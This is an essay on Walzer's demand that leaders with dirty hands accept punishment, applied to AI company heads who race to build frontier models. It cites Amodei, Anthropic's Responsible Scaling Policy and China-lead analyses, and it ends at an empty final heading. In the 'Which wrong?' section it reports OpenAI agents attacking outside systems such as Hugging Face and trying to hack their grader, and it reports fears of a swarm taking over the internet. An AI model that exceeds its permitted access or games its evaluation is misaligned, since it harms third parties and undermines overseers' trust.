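# Walzer's demand that leaders with dirty hands accept punishment, applied to AI executives

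## What did Walzer mean by punishing rulers with dirty hands?

The problem of dirty hands is the question of whether a leader can do what is right on the whole and, by the same act, commit a real moral wrong. The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Political Action* (1973) that this happens, and that it happens often in politics. He took the name from Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*, in which the Communist leader Hoerderer says he has plunged his arms in filth and blood and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer thought nobody could. He also argued that such leaders should be honoured for the good they did and punished for the wrong, a demand that still divides philosophers who agree with him that leaders can have dirty hands.

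Walzer's demand can now be applied to a case he did not have in mind. The head of one of the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence systems may believe that building ever stronger systems quickly is dangerous, yet do it anyway to match or beat rivals. This is racing, and the usual defence of it, the necessity claim, is that a worse actor would otherwise build them first. If that claim is true, an executive who races looks something like Walzer's leaders, who are right on the whole but still answerable for a wrong. It is then fair to ask what accepting punishment would involve. The answer depends heavily on what Walzer meant by punishment, and he left much of that unexplained.

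### The candidate and the prisoner

Walzer's essay continued a debate from a symposium on the rules of war in the same journal, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. Thomas Nagel had suggested there that a person might face two courses of action and do wrong by taking either. R. B. Brandt thought this impossible because careful calculation would always show that one course was right or that the choice did not matter. R. M. Hare attributed the appearance of such dilemmas to moral education, which teaches people simple principles that sometimes conflict with better, higher-level reasoning. In his view, the higher-level reasoning settles the matter.

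Walzer began with the common belief that politicians are morally worse than everyone else. Other entrepreneurs in an open society hustle and lie too, but he gives three reasons for singling out politicians. They claim to act for us and in our name while also serving themselves, they rule over us, and they use or threaten violence against us as well as against foreigners. He allows that people can get dirty hands in private life, but he thinks the problem arises most dramatically in politics.

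One of Walzer's two cases concerns winning power. To win an important election, a candidate known for his principles must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss (a local party organiser who can deliver votes) over school construction contracts for the next four years. He refuses even to consider it. Walzer finds this uninteresting if the candidate is merely squeamish, but he may have better reasons. His supporters might back him because they believe he makes no such deals, or he might suspect that his own ambition, and not the cause, makes the deal tempting. He may simply see that the deal is dishonest and will corrupt his relations with other people. Walzer concludes that when enough depends on the election, we hope the candidate will overcome his scruples, and that we want him to make the deal rather than someone who has no scruples.

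The other case concerns the use of power. A politician wins office during a long colonial war by promising peace and decolonisation. He goes to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels and finds a terrorist campaign under way. His officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, the location of bombs hidden in apartment buildings and set to go off within twenty-four hours. He gives the order, although he believes that torture is always wrong and said so angrily throughout his election campaign. Walzer explained in an interview that he had the Algerian War in mind, as quoted in the literature survey *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze, 2023).

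Philosophers have since turned Walzer's hidden bombs into a stock example, the ticking-bomb scenario, and removed the uncertainty. Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, objects that this version has little to do with government, because real officials only suspect that they hold the right person, torture yields unreliable information, and rulers often invoke necessity falsely. The objection is fair to the later versions but less so to Walzer's, in which the prisoner only "probably" knows where the bombs are and the leader acts on a conviction that may be mistaken. Walzer uses that uncertainty later in the essay, when he discusses the weight of the penalty.

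Both men chose to seek office, and Walzer confines his discussion to people who have made that choice. He thinks most of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things. A politician who takes the position and then refuses to act keeps his hands clean but fails the people who depend on him. Walzer repeated this in the 2023 interview. Christina Nick disagrees, arguing that someone already facing such a decision will violate a serious moral value whatever they do.

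### Why sadness is not enough

Walzer compares the leader who orders torture with St. Augustine's melancholy soldier, who fights in a just war and grieves over the killing. Augustine thought such killing would sadden a good man, but he did not think it was wrong. The leader believes that what he did was wrong, and so do his supporters, who may expect "more than melancholy" from him. He should believe himself guilty. His willingness to acknowledge and bear that guilt, and perhaps to do penance for it, is the only evidence he can offer that he is good enough for politics and not too good for it.

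Walzer illustrates the difference with firing squads. Some armies and prisons load a few of the rifles with blanks so that no member of the squad knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is not wrongful, Walzer says, this is a kindness, because it spares innocent men guilt they have no reason to feel. But suppose a man believes the victim is innocent and takes part for some overriding reason. The blanks could comfort him only if he did not seriously hold that belief, because otherwise he would know he was guilty however the rifles were loaded.

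Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, would say that, given the facts as Walzer sets them out, both of his politicians made the correct decision in a hard case and have clean hands. Walzer considers three ways of defending this view.

Walzer argues that moral life consists partly of shared rules, so nobody makes decisions in isolation, and people often have to explain to others why they broke a rule. He therefore finds it improbable that each decision can be judged solely by its own options, the available knowledge and the likely results, as a utilitarian might judge it. On that utilitarian view, a leader who weighs these honestly can make a mistake, even a terrible one, but cannot commit a crime.

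Walzer argues against the view that moral rules are only guidelines, summaries of what has proved useful. On that view, breaking a rule for good reason would call for no guilt and might even justify some pride. His evidence is the way people defend themselves, and he uses J. L. Austin's distinction between a justification, which denies fault, and an excuse, which admits it. In Hamlet's "I must be cruel only to be kind," "must" is the excuse and kindness is the justification, but the kindness does not stop the cruelty from being cruelty.

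Hare's subtler defence is that guilt is useful because people who feel it do not readily break good rules. Walzer replies that a leader who accepts that guilt is merely useful has no reason left to believe he is guilty, and the more fully he accepts it, the less guilt he is likely to feel. It is also odd to encourage an innocent man to suffer.

In a footnote, Walzer rejects a fourth position, which he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On this view, a leader with dirty hands is anxious because the outcome is still unknown, and the act was justified if the good result arrives and a crime if it does not. Walzer replies that the victims might forgive the leader, but "history has no powers of absolution", and that good results usually have many causes besides the act. An executive who expects a good outcome to absolve them would be siding with Merleau-Ponty against Walzer.

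These replies describe well how people talk and feel after breaking a serious rule, but they are weaker evidence that those people have actually done wrong. Walzer half concedes this when he writes that we know we have done wrong, "or at least we feel that way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* records Kai Nielsen's objection that a leader who picks the lesser of two evils may feel guilty without being guilty. Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, agrees with the sceptics that one moral duty can override another, but argues that an act required by necessity may still be wrong.

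On this view, a ruler who makes the best available choice is still left with a moral remainder, which may be guilt or a debt to the people wronged. Walzer mentions debt only in passing, crediting Robert Nozick with the suggestion that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may afterwards have a duty to make reparations. A ruler can settle a debt by making reparations, without anyone being condemned. Walzer is concerned with guilt, which seems to call for something more like punishment.

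### Three ways of answering for it

Walzer finds three traditions of thought about what should follow when a good leader really has committed a crime. He associates them loosely with neoclassical, Protestant and Catholic outlooks. Each seems to him partly right, but he says he cannot combine them into a wholly right view.

Machiavelli represents the neoclassical tradition. He holds that the founder of a republic must do terrible things, as Romulus did when he murdered his brother, and that success will excuse him. Walzer insists that this excuse is not a justification, because if the murder had been justified, Machiavelli would not have needed to teach good men how not to be good. Only those who do bad things well are rewarded, with power and glory. Machiavelli names no penalty, and he doesn't say what the successful prince thinks of himself. Walzer guesses that he basks in his glory.

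Max Weber, the German sociologist, describes the inner life that Machiavelli leaves out. In his lecture "Politics as a Vocation", the politician uses violence knowing that it endangers his soul, does what responsibility requires, and suffers for it ever after. Walzer admires this tragic hero but distrusts him. A leader who lies, intrigues and sends men to their deaths with a heavy heart tells us that we cannot know how much he suffers. He is right, because he alone decides how much he should suffer. We suspect him of masochism or hypocrisy, and Walzer remarks that we are often wrong, but not always. Weber tries to settle the matter within the politician's conscience, and Walzer thinks it cannot and should not be settled there.

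Albert Camus is a lapsed representative of the Catholic tradition. The heroes of his play *The Just Assassins* are terrorists in Tsarist Russia who are ready to die for having killed. Execution ends their guilt, and they go to the scaffold happy. Walzer concedes that the argument looks bizarre when stated so baldly, but he thinks Camus exaggerated a sensible doctrine, which he tries to recover. It holds that political action has limits and that those who exceed them must suffer a penalty.

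Walzer explains the idea by comparing it with civil disobedience, the open breaking of a law by people who accept the legal consequences. The just assassin and the civil disobedient both break rules to do what they believe they should, and both take responsibility by "accepting punishment or doing penance". But while the state punishes civil disobedients, who break its laws for moral reasons, nobody punishes leaders with dirty hands, who break moral rules for reasons of state.

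Walzer writes the famous passage about honour and punishment in the conditional. If someone enforced moral rules against rulers, dirty hands would be no problem, because we would honour the leader for the good he did and punish him for the bad. We would punish him for the same reasons we punish anyone else, but Walzer declines to say what those are, writing that "it is not my purpose here to defend any particular view of punishment". He then gives up on enforcement, because there seems to be no way to establish such a penalty and no authority, apart from the priest in the confessional, that could take on the task.

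Walzer holds both that the leader must be punished and that no one is in a position to punish him. He still prefers Camus's model, because it forces us at least to imagine a fitting penalty and therefore to look closely at the crime. Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, argues that readers have largely overlooked how central punishment is to the essay, and Walzer's preference for Camus supports that claim.

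Punishment in the ordinary sense is a burden that others, entitled to do so, impose on someone for a wrong, and it expresses condemnation. Camus's assassins don't fit this definition well, because they reject the authority of the despotism that executes them. Walzer himself calls their execution "not so much punishment as self-punishment and expiation", which puts it close to penance, a burden that wrongdoers take on themselves. He moves between "punishment" and "penance" without marking the change. The difference could matter a great deal for a leader whom no court is pursuing, who might do penance without ever being punished in the ordinary sense.

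At the end of the essay, Walzer writes that we will not abolish lying, but we might have less of it "if we contrived to deny power and glory to the greatest liars". Until Hoerderer's revolution succeeds, he says, we must make sure that Hoerderer is punished, and we will dirty our own hands in doing so. Zaibert, who works mainly on the theory of punishment, extends this last point to all punishment, because punishing means deliberately making someone suffer, which is normally a bad thing to do.

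### Five conditions for a fitting penalty

Walzer never lists what a proper penalty would need, but his complaints about Weber and his reasons for preferring Camus imply some tests. Five can be reconstructed from the last four pages of his essay.

1. The penalty answers a specific wrong. The leader "commits a determinate crime, and he must pay a determinate penalty". The general strain of high office would not count, since it answers to no act in particular.

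2. Others fix it. The trouble with Weber's hero is that "he himself fixes the price he pays". Walzer's talk of penance might seem to let leaders choose their own burden after all. But the penance he has in mind belongs to the Catholic confessional, where the priest sets it and the penitent carries it out.

3. It is public. Sometimes, Walzer writes, the hero's suffering "needs to be socially expressed", because its expression, like punishment, confirms our sense that certain acts are wrong. He does say "sometimes", and the confessional, the only authority he can name, is private.

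4. It comes to an end. Once the leader has paid, "his hands will be clean again", or as clean as hands get. Walzer's reason has to do with the ruled as much as the ruler: we do not want people who have lost their souls to govern us.

5. It is heavy enough to make a leader hesitate. Politicians break moral rules without ever being certain that they must, and "we don't want them to do that too quickly or too often".

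These conditions are not equally well supported. The first two rest on plain statements. The third gets some support from Zaibert, who also identifies the penalty's "determinate" and "socially expressed" character as the reason Walzer prefers the Catholic approach. Richard Bellamy, however, opposes publicity. As Nick and de Wijze summarise his argument, democratic leaders should wear "clean gloves" and keep their dirty acts secret, so that citizens go on believing in liberal democracy even though it always falls short of its ideals. Dennis Thompson says such leaders "have doubly dirty hands", because hiding the wrong also lets them avoid being held to account for it.

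Demetris Tillyris criticizes the fourth condition because he thinks Walzer treats wrongdoing in politics as an occasional lapse from which a leader can recover. If wrongdoing is a constant part of politics, leaders must get used to it, and no final penalty will make them clean. Walzer cites an old precedent in a footnote. Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, suggested that soldiers who had killed in war might abstain from communion for three years. Walzer calls this an early form of the idea of dirty hands, but adds that Basil was concerned with impurity, which is not quite guilt. The precedent still supports Walzer, because the abstention ends after a period set by others.

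Condition five involves the most inference. Walzer says that the moral stakes must be very high, by which he means that people must value the rules rightly. He supposes that this explains Camus's extremism. A heavy penalty might work indirectly, by showing everyone, including the leader, how much the broken rule matters. Walzer does not say that it should deter leaders through fear, as a fine deters motorists. A trivial penalty would fail whether its purpose was to deter leaders or to show the rule's importance.

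To punish a leader, the public would have to judge afterwards whether the wrong was justified, and Hall argues that citizens in existing democracies rarely have the information to do so. On Walzer's account, they can know without that judgment that a leader who ordered torture did wrong, since torture is wrong either way, but they need it to decide whether the leader also deserves honour.

### The later threshold

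Walzer seldom returned to dirty hands, and mostly when writing about war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he argued that the Allied bombing of German cities was gravely immoral but could be justified early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory was a real prospect. He called this a supreme emergency. He gives no date for its end, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it at roughly the close of 1941. Walzer thought later raids on German cities were simply wrong, as were the raids on Japan, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to Nick and de Wijze, a supreme emergency requires that the enemy threaten the community's existence and be driven by an evil ideology that would shock the conscience of mankind.

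In an essay published in 2004, Walzer set a stricter limit, under which dirty hands are not permissible when the danger is "anything less than communal death". A leader who does act at that point still becomes a moral criminal, and Walzer again likens him to Camus's just assassins. Neither of the 1973 cases would meet this limit. The bombs threaten many people in one city but not a whole community, and the candidate in the school contracts case would simply be a corrupt politician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the change a dramatic shift, and Zaibert also sees it as further restricting the problem's scope.

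Walzer's own remarks in 2023 point to something less drastic. When De Wijze suggested in the interview that he seemed to accept a lower threshold in civilian or peacetime cases than in war, Walzer answered, "Right, but the issue is of the same sort." This is better evidence of his settled view than an inference from essays about war. It suggests that the severe test governs the killing of innocents in war, while something closer to the 1973 standard still holds in peacetime. But it leaves the peacetime threshold undefined, which matters for AI racing. A claim that one company must stay ahead of a worse one might satisfy the 1973 standard, which Walzer applied to a candidate's election, but it would satisfy the 2004 standard only if it concerned the survival of whole communities.

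Walzer's later work adds little on punishment. *Dirty Hands Revisited* (2023), written for an issue of *The Journal of Ethics* marking the fiftieth anniversary of his 1973 essay, sets out to answer some of his critics and restate his central ideas. Its abstract does not mention punishment, though its references include de Wijze's paper on punishing dirty hands. In their overview of the same issue, Nick and de Wijze cite only the 1973 essay for Walzer's position on punishment. They also present two objections from people who otherwise accept that dirty hands are possible. De Wijze argues that none of the standard justifications for punishment fits an act that was right on the whole, and Neil Levy argues that a leader with no genuine chance to act morally deserves no blame.

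## Can the head of an AI company have dirty hands in Walzer's sense?

An executive who races to build AI has dirty hands in Walzer's sense only if racing is right on the whole and also wrongs someone. AI leaders rely on the necessity claim to argue that racing is right on the whole, and some have recently stated that claim quite precisely.

### The necessity claim in the leaders' words

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written about this dilemma at length. Semafor summarised his January 2026 essay as arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that if careful developers stayed out, people would lose the benefits of AI or authoritarian states would get it instead, but that going too quickly would be "reckless". Anthropic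 had looked for a middle way. Amodei became convinced that the whole industry must slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

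Only the point about authoritarian states is a necessity claim. The others would be reasons to build AI even if Anthropic had no rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed this difference, and in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he asked Amodei to say outright whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. An executive who answers yes is arguing purely from necessity, because only the rivals stand in the way of a pause. One who answers no thinks building AI is worth its risks, and so has much less of a dilemma. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would answer no. Amodei's September essay leaves some room for a yes, since the highest of its four ascending levels of agreement with China is a full pause, according to a column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026).

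Amodei also denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He calls its strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. He concedes that this works better for a company that is ahead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". That concession brings the strategy close to racing as defined here, despite his denial.

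Anthropic had already rewritten its own rules on similar reasoning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by the research institute GovAI, recounts that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would "set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do their safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

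An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. One case is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in the case the necessity claim describes, in which a careless rival is level or ahead. By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and the policy still had an appendix on competitors.

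Heads of rival companies have said less. *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (Infobae, 2026) notes that, within two days in September, the chiefs of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all called for slower progress, but no two of them proposed the same thing. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*. Musk's remark about research comes nearest to a plea of necessity, because it implies that no single company controls the pace. None of the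 three explained in these replies why his own company must keep building in the meantime.

Politicians have been blunter. The New Indian Express column quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Amodei frames his company's dilemma in terms that both men share, though they reject his conclusion that the industry should slow down.

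### An executive beside a ruler

Walzer singles out politicians because they act in our name, rule over us and use violence. These reasons apply to the heads of AI companies to different degrees.

Walzer says that other entrepreneurs merely cater to our interests, whereas a politician has causes that he claims will benefit all of us together. Amodei makes the same kind of claim when he writes that Anthropic set out to help the world gain AI's benefits and to reduce the risk from everyone's models, including those of other companies. But nobody asked him to do it. When Walzer's candidate decides to run, he makes a commitment to the people who think the election matters, and they can hold him to it. An AI executive answers to a board, investors, staff and customers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board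 approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without a vote by anyone outside the company.

Walzer also thinks that a politician cannot serve us without serving himself, since success brings him power and glory. For an executive, it brings money too. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing in the autumn of 2026 that observers expected to value it above two trillion dollars, according to the same New Indian Express column. Such an executive has even more reason than Walzer's candidate to doubt his own motives. In Anthropic's version of the necessity claim, the company must stay near the front to do good, so its interests and the public's coincide. The claim may still be true, but this overlap means that outsiders should not take the executive's word for it.

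An AI executive only partly resembles Walzer's politician as a ruler. The politician is "the visible architect of our restraint", who taxes, licenses and forbids, and no AI company can do that. But Walzer adds that the politician "takes chances for our greater good" which put some of us in danger, that politics is his adventure and not always ours, and that he has a confidence in his own judgment that would be presumptuous in anyone. This describes an executive who builds a technology he believes could cause a catastrophe. The Tribune's *Direction is correct* reported that Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister and an adviser to Anthropic, said in September that the speed of frontier research was "too important to be left to the labs". Walzer's politician at least won an election before he took chances with other people's lives, so an executive who takes them without one looks, if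 anything, more answerable.

The comparison is weakest on violence. Walzer notes that officials who act in our name are often killers, and he takes from Weber the idea that politics is closely tied to force. An AI executive commands no police or army. Amodei leaves coercion to governments, proposing for instance that they be able to block models they find unsafe. In July OpenAI's agents did attack other people's systems, but no executive ordered them to, which matters a good deal in identifying the wrong.

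An executive could still have dirty hands, because Walzer allowed that people can get them in private life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its entry on dirty hands with a businessman. In Anthony Trollope's novel *The Way We Live Now*, Lady Carbury defends the swindler Melmotte by arguing that he may ruin hundreds but create a world in which millions are rich and happy. "One cannot measure such men by the ordinary rule," she says. She denies that Melmotte does evil, whereas a believer in dirty hands would agree that millions may benefit and still call ruining the hundreds wrong.

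The philosopher Wesley Cragg applied the problem to business in an essay on bribery. Bribery resembles a race, because a company that refuses to pay may lose the contract to one that pays. But the company that pays usually protects its own sales and jobs, and it is hard to see why that should make the bribe right on the whole. In Walzer's election case, people who want the candidate to make the deal think the result matters to everyone. An executive who wants to claim dirty hands has to meet the same standard. The claim that everyone would otherwise have been less safe is at least the right kind of reason, if it is true, while the prospect of losing the market is only a commercial excuse.

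### Which wrong?

Walzer's leader commits an easily identified crime, whereas racing to build AI is a policy carried out over years that could involve three different wrongs.

The clearest case is harm to outsiders. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Amodei describes a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, and says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

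Hugging Face did nothing to deserve this and never agreed to take part, but the intrusion is a poor example of dirty hands. Walzer's leader orders the torture because he thinks it will save lives, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose the break-in for the sake of something better. It looks more like an accident or negligence, for which a company might owe an apology and compensation even if nobody faced a dilemma. The incident matters more as a warning. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, as badly misaligned as this one, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An executive who believes that and keeps up the pace can foresee another intrusion.

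Breaking a safety promise fits Walzer's pattern better, because someone does it on purpose and for a reason. People dispute whether Anthropic broke one. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, and that some now consider safety commitments from AI companies worthless. An insider who had pushed for the policy change answered in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

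On the insider's account, the fault was letting people believe the company had made a firmer promise than it had. Some people probably relied on that impression, and Amodei himself says that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. The fault may be small, though. The philosopher Bernard Williams separated what is morally "disagreeable or distasteful" in politics from what is criminal, and he put broken promises and misleading statements in the milder group. The Stanford Encyclopedia goes further and suggests that most things in that group are normally wrong but permissible in some circumstances. A broken safety promise has a date and a text, so it easily meets the first of the five conditions, that a penalty should be for a specific wrong. It is about as serious as the candidate's deal over school contracts, and much less serious than the torture.

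The most serious wrong that might dirty these leaders' hands is imposing the risk itself. If their own warnings are right, they are exposing billions of people to a chance of disaster without their consent. Imposing a risk without consent may not always wrong people. Drivers and power stations put strangers at risk every day, and most of us accept that when the risk is small, the benefits are widely shared and someone enforces precautions. Amodei's position fits this pattern, since he thinks the size of the risk depends on developers' choices and the right choices can make it very small. On that view, the wrong is building carelessly or too fast.

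Anthropic's policy gives a clear way to tell when that line has been crossed. A table in the policy lists what the company plans to do in one column and what every frontier developer should do in another. For AI that could compress two years of progress into one, the second column says that developers should argue strongly that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic lists several projects in the first column, then says that it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced. It has published a standard but reserved the right to fall short of it if rivals do.

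Suppose that Anthropic one day trains or deploys such a model without meeting its own recommended standard, because a careless competitor is close behind. Its chief executive would have done something the company advised everyone against, for a reason he thinks good, and it would affect people who had no say in it. That would be a specific act, close to the kind Walzer describes.

Amodei may not believe that he is guilty, whereas Walzer's leader thinks that torture is wrong and that he has done it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has navigated its tensions "imperfectly and made many mistakes", but that its record "validates the overall strategy". He admits errors of execution and offers what J. L. Austin would call a justification for the rest. Walzer says that a man who was only a politician would pretend his hands were clean, but Amodei may sincerely see no wrong in what he has chosen. In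 that case he is closer to the utilitarians than to Walzer, and he might be right.

### Justified, wrong or spattered

If racing is simply justified, there is nothing to punish. The best argument that it is justified is that several companies and states can build powerful AI, so one company's refusal will not prevent it, while a careful company at the front lowers the total risk by finding safer methods that others copy. On this argument, people outside the company face less danger than if it had stayed out, and it is hard to see how an act that makes people safer could wrong them. Torturing the prisoner protects other people at his expense, whereas racing would protect the same people it endangers. Some think that even slowing down would be a mistake. Elliot Leavy's 2026 article in UnHerd, for instance, is titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

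The argument depends on the claim that a careful company lowers the total risk, and Amodei's concession that the leader speeds up the field counts against that claim. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into two races, one towards better safety practices and the other towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He considers the safety practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the bargain is a bad one. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, and the company is not well placed to judge its own effect.

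Others think the necessity is false, in which case the executive is simply doing wrong. Much of the recent evidence concerns China. Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought, in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power. From what he calls preliminary analysis, he concludes that it could run research below full speed and keep its lead, because this multiyear advantage matters more than a lead of a few months in research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and thirteen to fourteen if they could not follow American work closely. They learn from American models, published techniques and cheaper versions of proven methods. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers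 would have roughly six months' less American progress to learn from, so the gap might barely change.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026) he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would give it military domination.

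These analyses weaken the claim that the country must race at full speed, but they are much less relevant to one company acting alone. If Anthropic slowed down on its own, its American competitors would keep their chips and could go on building. Anthropic justifies its policy change by what competitors would do, whichever country they are in. If the estimates hold, they therefore remove much of a government's excuse for racing, but less of a lone chief executive's.

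Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. In September he wrote that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to brake from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström revised the 50 to 85 because Anthropic had offered to wait only 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build its successors. The analogy is effective because a driver can't excuse himself by pointing out that other cars are heading for the same edge. But it works only if the company's own car can take everyone over and the danger does not depend on who is driving. Amodei denies the second condition because he thinks that how a company builds AI largely determines how dangerous it is. Neither man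 can prove his case with the models that exist now.

The remaining answer is that the head of an AI company contributes to harms that others inflict. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein studied aid agencies in refugee camps, such as those in the Congo, where armed factions exploit the food and medicine the agencies bring. If the agencies leave, they abandon people who are suffering, and if they stay, they contribute to the harm the factions do. Rubenstein calls this "spattered hands" rather than dirty hands, because the agencies do not intentionally do harm to avoid a greater evil.

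An AI executive might say that he is in the same position as the aid agencies, because he does not want a catastrophe and only his competitors' recklessness keeps him from going slower. For some harms this is a fair description. If a criminal gets past a model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, the company that tried to prevent this has contributed to a wrong that is mainly someone else's. But an aid agency hands out food, which becomes a danger when armed men seize it, whereas a developer makes the dangerous thing itself and could lose control of a model even if nobody meant any harm. The company is also one of the competitors that the other companies complain about. Walzer's politicians could make much the same excuse, since "it is the others who set the terms of the competition", and he did not think that this made their hands clean.

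### Working to change the circumstances

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on dirty hands, adds a condition that bears directly on races. A plea of necessity is unconvincing unless the person who makes it also works to change the circumstances that create the necessity. Other people's decisions often limit a person's options, and somebody who regrets the wrong will want it to become unnecessary. A company that pays bribes because its rivals do should at least be asking the government to prosecute everyone who pays, itself included. If it never asks, it is probably content with the arrangement.

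In AI, the circumstance to change is the lack of any agreement to go slower, so the calls of September 2026 are important evidence about whether the plea is sincere. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and asked for industry-wide and then international limits on the pace of progress. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons, and in November he proposed binding legislation. In July, as Ana Maria Constantin describes in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026), Hassabis had proposed an American standards body, modelled on the organisation that polices Wall Street brokers, that would test the most capable models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary.

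Governments mostly turned down the AI leaders' plea for a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) reports that Trump rejected the slowdown and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Coady's condition requires leaders to try, whether or not they succeed, so a refusal does not make the plea hollow unless the leader treats it as permission to carry on as before.

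It is doubtful how hard the leaders have worked. Some of their employees acted before they did. In July, more than 1,000 staff at AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei had long argued for regulation, but he still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. This view is respectable, but it means that, by his own account, he spent three years in a race he considered risky before asking everyone to slow down.

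Critics also doubt that Amodei is trying to change the right circumstance. The New Indian Express column points out that he asks the United States to slow down while also widening its lead over China, by restricting chips and protecting American models from copying. The column then cites a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and how sure the players are that there is a prize. Amodei fears the outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. In the model, cutting off the laggard's chips doesn't end that situation, but it does end if the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought. The columnist counts three paragraphs on chips in the September essay and one sentence on sharing information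 about incidents with Beijing. If the model is roughly right, persuading Chinese leaders that the danger is real would do more to remove the necessity than outrunning them.

The condition should also cover what a leader does to make the circumstances worse. When a company releases a stronger model, it gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and they can then claim that hurrying is necessary. Amodei's concession about being ahead shows that he knows this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that he suggests a law should impose on everyone. A collective-action problem can explain part of the difference, since a company that waits alone puts itself at a disadvantage, but it can explain all of it only if the extra weeks would make Anthropic lose its place.

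The leaders differ in how well they meet Coady's condition. Amodei and Hassabis have published proposals that would bind their own companies as well as others, so outsiders can check whether they keep pressing for them. Altman has promised to match one of Amodei's steps. Musk has offered a three-word endorsement and a prediction that research will not slow. Because he runs one of the companies doing that research, his plea of necessity is the least convincing.

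## Does anyone deserve punishment for a necessary wrong?

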